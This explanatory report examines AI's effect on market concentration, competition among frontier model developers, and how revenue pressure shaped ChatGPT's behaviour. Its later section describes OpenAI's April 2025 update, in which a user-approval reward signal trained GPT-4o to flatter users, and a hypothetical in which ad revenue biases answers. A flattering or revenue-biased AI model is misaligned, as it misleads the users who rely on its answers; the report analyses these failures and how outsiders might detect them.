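The adoption rate also depends on the survey question. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the Census figure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, while the Bureau was asking about AI used to produce goods and services, and jumped to about 18% when it began asking about any business function. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. None of these figures should be compared with the 15% threshold without adjusting the model to match, because the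 threshold would probably change too.

The adoption rate at which concentration peaks also depends partly on how Firooz and colleagues measure concentration. In their model, they use the share of sales held by the top 10% of firms. The most productive firms adopt AI first, so firms that adopt after the first 10% are outside this group, and any sales they win from the leaders reduce measured concentration. A peak not far above 10% adoption is therefore unsurprising. The researchers found a similar rise and fall for the top 1% of firms, but that peak need not come at the same adoption rate.

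The timing also does not fit the model. By the Census measure, far fewer than 15% of firms used AI for most of the period from 2019 to 2025. At that level of adoption, the model predicts that concentration should still have been rising with AI use, but the link had already disappeared from the data.

Part of the difficulty is that the Census survey and the concentration data cover different firms. Allen reports that about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. A café that starts using a chatbot to write its menus raises the national adoption rate without taking sales from any listed company. The mechanism depends on whether AI reaches the firms that compete with an industry's leaders.

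The evidence on that question is mixed. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with 20 or more employees, but did not change significantly among smaller ones. A chart in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, runs to October and shows growth in every size group. AI use remains much more common among large firms, at 40.7% of those with 250 or more employees compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Allen points out that adoption rates alone cannot show whether large firms gain more, because a large firm has more employees who might use AI and can report using it even if the effect on its business is small.

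The link could also have weakened without any turning point. The technology may have changed. Firooz and colleagues cite research by Roxana Mihet and co-authors, who found that cheaper computing favoured large firms with plenty of data, while the advances behind large language models favoured smaller firms that had used less AI. Job advertisements may also have become a worse measure of AI use, now that firms can buy AI tools without hiring specialists. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a noisier measure would push all the correlations towards zero, and the link with markups stayed positive in the same data.

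### Why markups can keep rising

Falling concentration would not necessarily mean that firms had lost market power. In the model, a firm's markup depends on how sensitive its customers are to price, and customers of larger firms are less sensitive:

markup = *e* / (*e* − 1), where *e* = 7.21 × *q*^(−0.24)

Here *q* is the firm's output relative to the economy-wide level, and *e* is the percentage of sales it would lose by raising its price by 1%. A firm with *q* = 1 has a markup of about 1.16. If it doubles its relative output, its markup rises to about 1.20.

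When AI gets cheaper, firms that use it have lower costs. They pass only part of the saving on to customers, so their markups rise, though customers may still pay less than before. This happens at both large and small adopters, and in the model it outweighs the shift of sales towards smaller firms with lower markups, so the average markup keeps rising even after concentration has started to fall.

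If firms instead adopt AI because the fixed cost has fallen, existing users' costs hardly change, and the average markup eventually declines as smaller firms gain sales. Firooz and colleagues infer from the positive correlation in their data that cheaper AI has been the main force. They use the relative price of graphics chips as a proxy for the price of AI. It fell by about 98% between 2010 and 2025, although they extrapolated the last part of that decline.

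Babina and colleagues' findings for the 2010s do not fit this explanation well. As AI-investing firms' sales grew by 19.5%, their cost of goods sold grew by 18% to 20%, depending on the controls, so the ratio of sales to costs, which determines the measured markup, barely changed. AI may have started to cut costs since then, but Firooz and colleagues do not test this directly.

Their markup measure also relies on cost of goods sold, so it is open to Shapiro and Yurukoglu's objection that a firm's measured markup can rise simply because the firm has grown. Since AI investment and firm growth were correlated in the 2010s, growth alone could explain some of the link between AI and markups.

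In a simulation by Firooz and colleagues, a subsidy worth about 3% of AI users' revenue reduced the sales share of the top 10% of firms but raised the average markup. If the model is right, the HHI is a poor guide to market power among adopters.

### Using AI and developing it

Firms that build AI may gain market power even where firms that only use it do not. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study by Calligaris and colleagues, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. But markups grew faster at firms that patented AI inventions, particularly in information and communication technology, where firms often sell AI as a product.

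Some of the rise in markups that Firooz and colleagues associate with using AI could have occurred at firms that develop it. An advertisement for a machine-learning engineer could come from a bank that wants to screen loans or from a software company that sells AI to banks. Babina and colleagues excluded the technology sectors, but Firooz and colleagues do not mention doing so.

The OECD study also found that sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated. Many start-ups enter the field and attract venture capital, but large established companies often buy them. The study's evidence on generative AI is only descriptive. It points to opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities.

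These results are relevant to frontier developers but don't measure them directly, because a company can patent an AI method for designing chips or sorting photographs without training a general-purpose model. The link between AI patents and markups is also a correlation. A patent could give a firm pricing power or be a by-product of profits it was already earning.

The model of Firooz and colleagues cannot fill this gap because it assumes competition among AI producers. A very large number of producers each sell a slightly different product, and none gains a noticeable market share. Anyone who pays an entry cost can join, so new producers enter until profits only cover that cost. Each producer charges a markup of 1.5, which follows from the researchers' assumptions about how easily buyers can substitute one AI product for another.

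Firooz and colleagues justify assuming free entry by pointing to the growing number of companies that make small, cheap language models. The assumption is harder to defend for frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief from June 2026, describes that market as "highly oligopolistic" despite rapid changes in leadership. In Firooz and colleagues' model, no developer can pull ahead of the rest, buy its rivals or withhold its best system from a customer.

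The assumption also affects the forecast for adopters. Doubling the number of AI producers in the model lowers the overall price of AI by about 29%, because buyers benefit from the greater variety. If the number fell, AI would become more expensive and some smaller firms would stop using it. Past the turning point, losing those users would raise concentration again, so the prediction that AI will help small firms catch up depends on enough developers remaining to keep AI cheap.

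## The market for frontier models

The forecast that AI will help smaller firms catch up assumes that many developers will keep competing to sell it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition between developers but also costs that favour a few large ones. Since then, many more developers have entered the market and prices have fallen steeply. Even so, three companies accounted for about 88% of US businesses' use of models in a 2025 survey.

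### Why few developers might remain

A developer pays the cost of training a model once, regardless of how much people use it. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion training equally good models, which each cost $1 per unit of use to run. Training adds $5 to the cost of each unit for a developer that sells 1 billion units, but only $0.50 for one that sells 10 billion, so their total costs are $6 and $1.50 per unit. At a price of $2 per unit, the larger developer makes a profit of $5 billion and the smaller one loses $4 billion.

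This advantage depends on the cost of training relative to the size of the market. If customers want 100 billion units, ten developers could sell 10 billion each. But developers can also spend more on training to get a better model, and if training costs and the market both grow tenfold, the larger market can support no more developers than the smaller one did.

Strong price competition makes it even harder to recover the upfront cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of producing one more unit. In the example, that price is $1, so neither developer would recover any of its $5 billion. Investors may cover such losses for years in the hope of later profits, but a company that runs out of willing investors has to leave the market or sell itself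 to a rival. A market with fierce price competition could therefore still become concentrated.

Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because they can adapt one general model to write code, translate letters and answer customer complaints. If a specialised model for each job cost $2 billion and a general model for all three cost $5 billion, three specialist developers would together spend $1 billion more than one generalist. The generalist could also use its income from programmers to pay for improvements that help translators.

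Users' data may add to a leading developer's advantage. A popular model gives its developer more records of what people ask and which answers they accept, and training on those records can make the model better and more popular. The OECD lists these feedback loops among the risks to competition. Training on user feedback doesn't always improve a model, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT‑4o on users' thumbs-up clicks.

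Vertical integration could also favour a few companies. An integrated company can add its own model to software that customers already buy, or give its own researchers first use of scarce chips. Google trains its Gemini models, runs them in its own data centres and sells them through its own cloud service, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger companies for money and computing power. Microsoft, for example, had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra.

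Korinek and Vipra are more concerned about a future in which AI can do any cognitive work. The market for models would then be the whole economy, and a company that dominated it would have political as well as economic power. They call this scenario speculative but think policymakers should prepare for it.

### Entry, falling prices and turnover

OpenAI's early lead didn't last. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT‑4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT‑4 on a public leaderboard, where users compare two answers and choose the better one. The leaderboard's scores can be converted into odds:

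chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it about a 55% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Anthropic's model was in fourth place, 54 points behind OpenAI's, and had about a 42% chance of beating OpenAI's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

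More companies have since entered the market. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and the number of models on offer grew from 22 to 453. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The OECD also found that eight developers have a model that offers the best performance available at its price, up from two about three years earlier. That position typically lasts only a few months.

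The eight developers do not all compete for the same customers. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose the best model costs $10 per million tokens, a slightly weaker one costs $3 and a much weaker one costs 10 cents. All three are on the OECD's frontier, because nobody sells a better model for the same price. But only the best model may be good enough for a customer with a very hard problem.

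Most of the new companies also publish their models' weights. In 2025 the number of model developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app makers access to models from many companies, roughly doubled to 85. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in a working paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, that only 10 of them sold closed models, the same number as in April.

The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. This is far more than the OECD's 80%, partly because the thousandfold estimate follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed standard. In the working paper, that standard is GPT‑4's performance, and the fall took about two years. Few customers saw their costs drop that much. They moved to better models instead, and the average price they paid per token stayed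 roughly level during 2025.

Falling prices are only weak evidence of competition. A journal article quoted in the newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger* gives three reasons for the decline: models need less computation to reach a given standard, hardware has become more efficient, and sellers compete. The first two would also lower a monopolist's costs, and a monopolist usually passes on part of a saving to customers.

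Closed developers seem to compete mainly by improving their models. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price while they were on sale, and new versions often launched at the same price as the old ones. Weighted by use, the chance of a price change in a given week was 0.9% for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones. Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so several sellers may offer the same model and undercut one another.

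Bills can rise even when the price per token falls, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than a person typing questions. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average price per token on its marketplace fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, but paid use grew 52-fold, so customers spent 8.4 times as much.

The evidence of turnover is stronger. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models that December handled about 60% of the traffic, and none had existed in February. A year later, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in first place and none from Google or xAI in the top ten.

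### A new leader in a concentrated market

A market can stay concentrated even when its leader changes often. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures has estimated developers' shares of the enterprise market since 2023. Its latest estimate, in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), is based on a survey of 495 decision-makers at US companies. Menlo asked them what share of their company's AI work went to each model, gave larger customers more weight, and compared the results with published financial figures.

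Their report puts Anthropic first with 40% of spending, followed by OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* also lists Meta at 8%. The earlier figures come from Menlo's 2024 report, quoted by Willison (2024) and NBC Miami, and from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025).

| Share of the enterprise market (%) | 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 |
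|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 34 | 25 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| Google | 7 | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Meta | 16 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Mistral | 6 | 5 | not listed | not listed |
| Cohere | 3 | 3 | not listed | not listed |
| HHI of the listed shares | 2,994 | 2,166 | 2,130 | 2,834 |

The calculations for the first and last columns are:

2023: 50² + 12² + 7² + 16² + 6² + 3² = 2,994

Late 2025: 40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834

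Adding the smallest companies would hardly change either total. The result for late 2025 also depends little on Meta's figure, since the top three companies alone contribute 2,770 points.

In two years OpenAI lost nearly half its market share and Anthropic more than tripled its own, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, ended only about 5% lower. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same HHI. That number was 3.3 in 2023 and 3.5 in late 2025.

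The leader can therefore change while concentration stays high. If Anthropic and OpenAI swapped market shares, the HHI would stay the same, because it depends only on the sizes of the shares. The swap would still matter for models' objectives, because a different company's specification would apply to the largest part of the market.

Concentration fell for a while as OpenAI lost share, with the HHI down to 2,166 in 2024, then rose again as Anthropic grew. The jump in the second half of 2025 may partly reflect different survey methods. The mid-year survey, described in Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), covered only 150 technical leaders and reported shares of usage, while the later one estimated spending.

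Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in this ranking. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each firm's survey ranks the company it invested in first, and the two cover different kinds of customer, so it is unclear which company was ahead. But both point to a concentrated market. A 56% share alone adds 3,136 points to the HHI, more than the total from Menlo's figures for late 2025.

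Andreessen Horowitz also found that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. These figures add up to more than 100% because a company can use both, so they cannot be used to calculate an HHI. The AI Index from Ramp, a corporate card provider, cannot be used this way either. It counts the firms that pay each developer, not how much they spend, so a firm with five subscriptions counts as much as one with a contract worth millions.

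A single HHI for all enterprise use may also understate concentration in particular kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues calculated the index for different uses of OpenRouter in 2025. It was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for many others, including programming, health and marketing. The index for the whole marketplace was lower because different developers led in different fields. Demirer and colleagues caution that these categories are not necessarily separate markets under competition law. For example, a translator could easily try another model, even if few do.

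None of these surveys measures private use of chatbots. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that OpenAI was well ahead in user numbers even though rival models were nearly as good. A fall in OpenAI's share of business spending does not show that it lost those users.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models could limit the power of closed developers by giving customers a cheaper alternative and by letting anyone with enough skill and computing power change a model's objectives. Both effects depend on how good the open-weight models are.

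Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly sold closed model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that makes scores comparable over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

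The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Measured the same way, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek‑R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, so there is no clear trend. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a typical lag of about four months.

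For many customers, a lag of three or four months matters little. Demirer and colleagues ranked OpenRouter's traffic by the capability of the model used and found that even the cutoff for the top tenth was well below the best model available. The lag matters more to customers who need the most capable model, for instance to find security flaws before attackers do.

Open-weight models are also about 90% cheaper than closed models of comparable intelligence, according to the journal version. The working paper estimated the discount by comparing the prices of 152 models, holding test scores and several other features constant. Being open-weight lowered the natural logarithm of the price by about 2, so an open-weight model cost e⁻², or about 14%, as much as a similar closed one. The discount is smaller at the top of the market. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September 2026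 cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower.

Open-weight models did not win most customers in 2025, despite their low prices. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Among the US companies that Tully and colleagues surveyed, open-weight models' share fell from 19% to 11% in a year.

App makers have since shifted toward open-weight models. OpenRouter reports that these models handled 78% of its tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, as they became good enough to run agents. Another service for app makers, run by the software company Vercel, saw a similar change, with open-weight models processing 56% of its tokens in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

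Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. If they handled 22% of the tokens for about 74% of the money, their tokens cost roughly ten times as much as those from open-weight models. Which group leads the market can therefore depend on whether share is measured in tokens or dollars. Dollars better indicate which developers can pay for the next training run. Tokens come closer to measuring how much work each developer's models do, though they exaggerate the role of agents, which reread the same files many times.

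Generalising from OpenRouter to the whole market is risky. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of all paid use of language models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open-weight use "incredibly imprecise". There is good evidence that app makers who shop around have moved to open-weight models, but not that large companies have done the same.

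Many of the models app makers now choose are Chinese. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and those six processed 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Some influence over models' objectives has thus moved to Chinese developers, who have their own values, although customers who run a model's weights themselves can retrain it.

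### How readily customers switch

Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may keep paying for closed models when similar ones cost a tenth as much because the closed models are better in ways that test scores miss, or because buyers care about privacy, customer support and a familiar brand. Those would be ordinary reasons to pay more, but if customers stay because switching is difficult, the developer has market power.

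Demirer and colleagues found that the share of customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. Most of those using several models still sent over 90% of their work to one, so they seem to have been trying out the others. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a company that used two models may have bought both from the same developer. Companies may also have bought other models, such as Claude, outside Azure, which the data would not show.

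Customers also tend to upgrade without changing developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, and use of rival models barely changed. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, 66% of teams had moved to a newer model from the same developer in the past year, and only 11% had switched developers.

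A growing market can explain both these findings and the large changes in market share, even though the two seem to conflict. Menlo estimated that business spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. A developer with half of the smaller market would have sales of $1.75 billion. If it kept every customer but gained no new business, its share would fall to 21%. OpenAI could therefore have lost its lead mainly because new spending went to other developers. In that case, developers would have had to compete hard for new customers but would have faced less risk of losing existing ones.

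However, a company that uses a single model may still be able to switch. It may stay because the model works well, and leave quickly if it gets worse. Tim Tully of Menlo told NBC Miami that programmers can move between models fairly quickly. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter make this easier because an app maker can change models without connecting to a new company's system. But the OECD warns that as agents become more deeply integrated into companies' IT systems, security concerns could raise the cost of switching and favour large companies that sell AI and security together.

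### Chips and cloud computing

Even if customers can switch, a rival needs enough computing power to train a good model and serve those customers. A few companies control much of the supply. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023 and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest US technology firms made about $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 reached $660 billion.

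These figures do not show that suppliers are shutting developers out. Cloud companies earn money by renting computers to developers, including ones that compete with their own models. Google and Amazon both sell access to Claude, for example. Developers are most at risk of being shut out when chips are scarce, because a cloud company that serves its own researchers first may have little left for anyone else. Energy shortages or tighter credit would also hurt small developers more than companies that already own data centres.

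Open-weight developers face the same constraint. Publishing a model's weights makes the model cheaper for others to use, but someone still has to pay to train the next one. If the companies that now publish the weights of their best models stopped doing so, customers could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind newer ones each month.

### AI that speeds up AI research

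Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. Whether this extends the leader's advantage depends on whether its rivals' research speeds up as much. For example, a developer might be three months ahead of its closest rival. If AI doubles the speed of only the leader's research, then in one year the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and its lead grows from 3 months to 15. If AI doubles both companies' speed, the rival remains equally far behind in capability but can reach the leader's current level in six weeks instead of three months.

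In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Readers cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

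Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had reported no significant acceleration a month earlier. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

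If Anthropic has accelerated and Google has not, Anthropic's lead over Google should grow. The two reports use different measures, though, so they are not enough to show that it is growing. METR's finding also suggests that open-weight developers may have halved their delay without getting any closer in capability. DeepSeek‑R1's lag in early 2025 was 130 days, while Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after an Anthropic model with the same score. But if Anthropic now improves twice as fast as before, it makes as much progress in 64 days as it used to make in 128. This comparison is rough because METR's estimate covers a narrower set of tasks than the index that Raschka used.

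Rivals can also benefit from the leader's work by using its public models to write their own code and by training their models to imitate its answers. A leader that wants to prevent this can keep its best model private.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

Comparisons of public models may understate how far ahead the leaders are. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, using private models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that some of their employees thought these models were too unsafe to release.

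Keeping a model private is expensive because a model that nobody can buy earns no direct revenue. The developer in the earlier example recovered its $5 billion training bill by selling billions of units. Keeping a model private makes commercial sense if the model speeds up research enough to improve later products, or if the developer sells access to a few customers at a high price. The OECD warns that selective access could favour large companies in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance by giving them capabilities that their smaller competitors could not buy.

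Developers can also have good reasons not to release a model, such as the risk that criminals would use it. But competition has little direct effect on a model that never leaves the company. Customers cannot reject such a model for following objectives they dislike, so any check on those objectives has to come from the developer's staff and owners, or from a government.

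## ChatGPT and the pull of revenue on model behaviour

Customers can reject a public model whose behaviour they dislike, but only if they notice the behaviour and can find a better model. This mattered for ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter them, and in February 2026, when it began to show advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's documents describe both changes in some detail, though they are better evidence of what the company did than of why it did it.

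### How flattery passed the tests

An update to ChatGPT usually combines many small changes to training, which staff first test separately. OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

A simplified example shows how a new reward signal can tip a model into flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight given to approval, the totals are:

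candid = 0.8 + 0.5*w*

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9*w*

With a weight of 0.4, the candid answer scores 1.00 and the flattering answer scores 0.96. Raising the weight to 0.6 changes those scores to 1.10 and 1.14, so training now favours flattery, although nobody has changed the main signal or asked for a more agreeable model.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The update generally did well in automated tests of behaviour, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to finding a model that was too agreeable. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand had misgivings, for example about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery. No test in the release process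 measured flattery, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec already discouraged it.

OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and the company began withdrawing it the following Monday.

None of this proves that OpenAI was pursuing revenue. A thumbs-up click measures approval, and in its first statement OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". But its A/B tests also track how much people use a model, and a company that sells subscriptions gains when people come back. Lange, who argues that developers owe users duties like a trustee's, would at first treat reliance on satisfaction scores as a failure of competence, because they are an imperfect guide to what is good for users. Lange sees a conflict of interest once a developer knows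 that a score is misleading but keeps using it because correcting it would reduce engagement. By that standard, the April update looks mostly like a mistake, since OpenAI reversed it within days, though a repeat would be harder to excuse.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even subtle changes, which it had not done in April. These reforms are useful, but OpenAI still decides whether a model passes.

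### Advertising below the answers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, contrasts Altman's remark with internal OpenAI documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026.

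OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It chooses ads by the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, by past chats. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but cannot read conversations.

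OpenAI's central promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Two months later, in March, it described the Model Spec as including a commitment not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording on time is narrower, because it leaves OpenAI to judge which time is beneficial.

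ChatGPT's advertising revenue grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, with tens of thousands of advertisers and ads in more than 40 countries. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These figures scale up recent sales to a full year, so the $3 billion rate may not last.

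Even the lower figure, $2 billion, is about a seventh of the projected $14 billion loss. But ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August, so the $2 billion comes to less than $2 per user a year, compared with $96 for a year of Go. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to earn more from each free user.

Advertising could influence ChatGPT's answers even if OpenAI never told the model to praise an advertiser. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or let the system optimise for outcomes such as purchases. Suppose 1,000 people ask which running shoes to buy, and an ad worth $1 a click appears below each answer. If the answer names three suitable pairs, perhaps six people click on the ad. If it only lists things to consider, perhaps ten do, so the vaguer answer earns $10 instead of $6. If OpenAI counted advertising revenue when choosing between two versions of a model,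 it would tend to choose the vaguer one, even with no advertiser involved in the decision.

To honor its promise, OpenAI therefore has to keep ad revenue out of its release decisions as well as its reward signals. It used user approval as one of the training signals for the flattering GPT‑4o, and decided to launch the model because users in the A/B test liked it.

New formats could also make answers and ads harder to tell apart. OpenAI has suggested that users may soon be able to question an ad directly before buying, and in August it said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. A label works well on a box below an answer, but independence is harder to define when the reply itself is about the advertiser's product.

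### What the Model Spec allows

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bans the model from pursuing revenue. In one example, a user who is short of money and needs help only with quick coding questions and emails asks about upgrading from the free plan. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Telling this user to upgrade would break the rule, but the model may recommend a paid plan to someone whose needs it fits.

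This rule concerns a model's objectives in a conversation. A model could follow it and still give the vaguer advice about running shoes if training had made such answers more common. Only a limit on how OpenAI trains and selects its models can prevent that, so the commitment it described in March matters more for advertising than the example of the free plan.

Advertisers have no rank of their own in the Spec's order of authority, which runs from OpenAI to business customers to users. In the 2025 version, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority. If an ad's text reached the model as either of these, the model should treat it as information and ignore any commands in it. An advertiser's wishes would count as instructions only if OpenAI or a business customer adopted them.

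OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages business customers to follow the same principles but does not require them to. A shop can therefore instruct its assistant to steer people towards the shop's goods, but OpenAI would break that promise if it did the same in ChatGPT for an advertiser.

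In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz found that the order of authority and the main commitments on objectivity and safety, which OpenAI calls red lines, had not changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are still defaults that customers and users can change.

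The revised text deals more directly with the behaviour of April 2025. It says a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that privately decides what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it and then let them decide, whereas the flattering GPT‑4o was liable to fuel their anger.

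Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A hard case for a company that sells ads would be a long, enjoyable conversation that does a lonely user some good and some harm. Continuing it would respect the user's choices, suggesting a break may be more caring, and advertising revenue depends on people staying. OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with how it balances the values, but the company makes the final choice.

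### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a free account can see whether ads carry labels. Checking whether they influence answers is much harder.

Researchers could test whether advertising influences ChatGPT's recommendations by asking it the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, then counting how often it recommends an advertiser's product. Suppose it does so in 23% of 1,000 answers with ads and 20% of 1,000 answers without. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers from each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of influence. A user couldn't detect a small bias from a single answer, but across a billion users it could redirect a great many purchases.

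This comparison would miss any influence that affected both groups. If the same model serves free and paying users, and OpenAI selected it partly for its effect on ad revenue, the two sets of answers would be equally biased. Comparing old answers with new ones would not isolate that influence either, because models change for many other reasons.

OpenAI has given little evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of its ads. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures and did not explain how it measured trust. Trust is also a poor test of independence, because users cannot object to a bias they don't notice, and those who tried the flattering version of GPT‑4o liked it.

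OpenAI has also published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules. Such a test can show that a model pushes upgrades on people who don't need them, but a few examples per rule are too few to reveal a bias of 3 percentage points.

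Competition makes checking harder in one respect. OpenAI's reasoning models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. The 2025 Spec gives two reasons for not showing it in full: competition and the risk of exposing improper content. A company with close rivals has more to lose by revealing how its models work.

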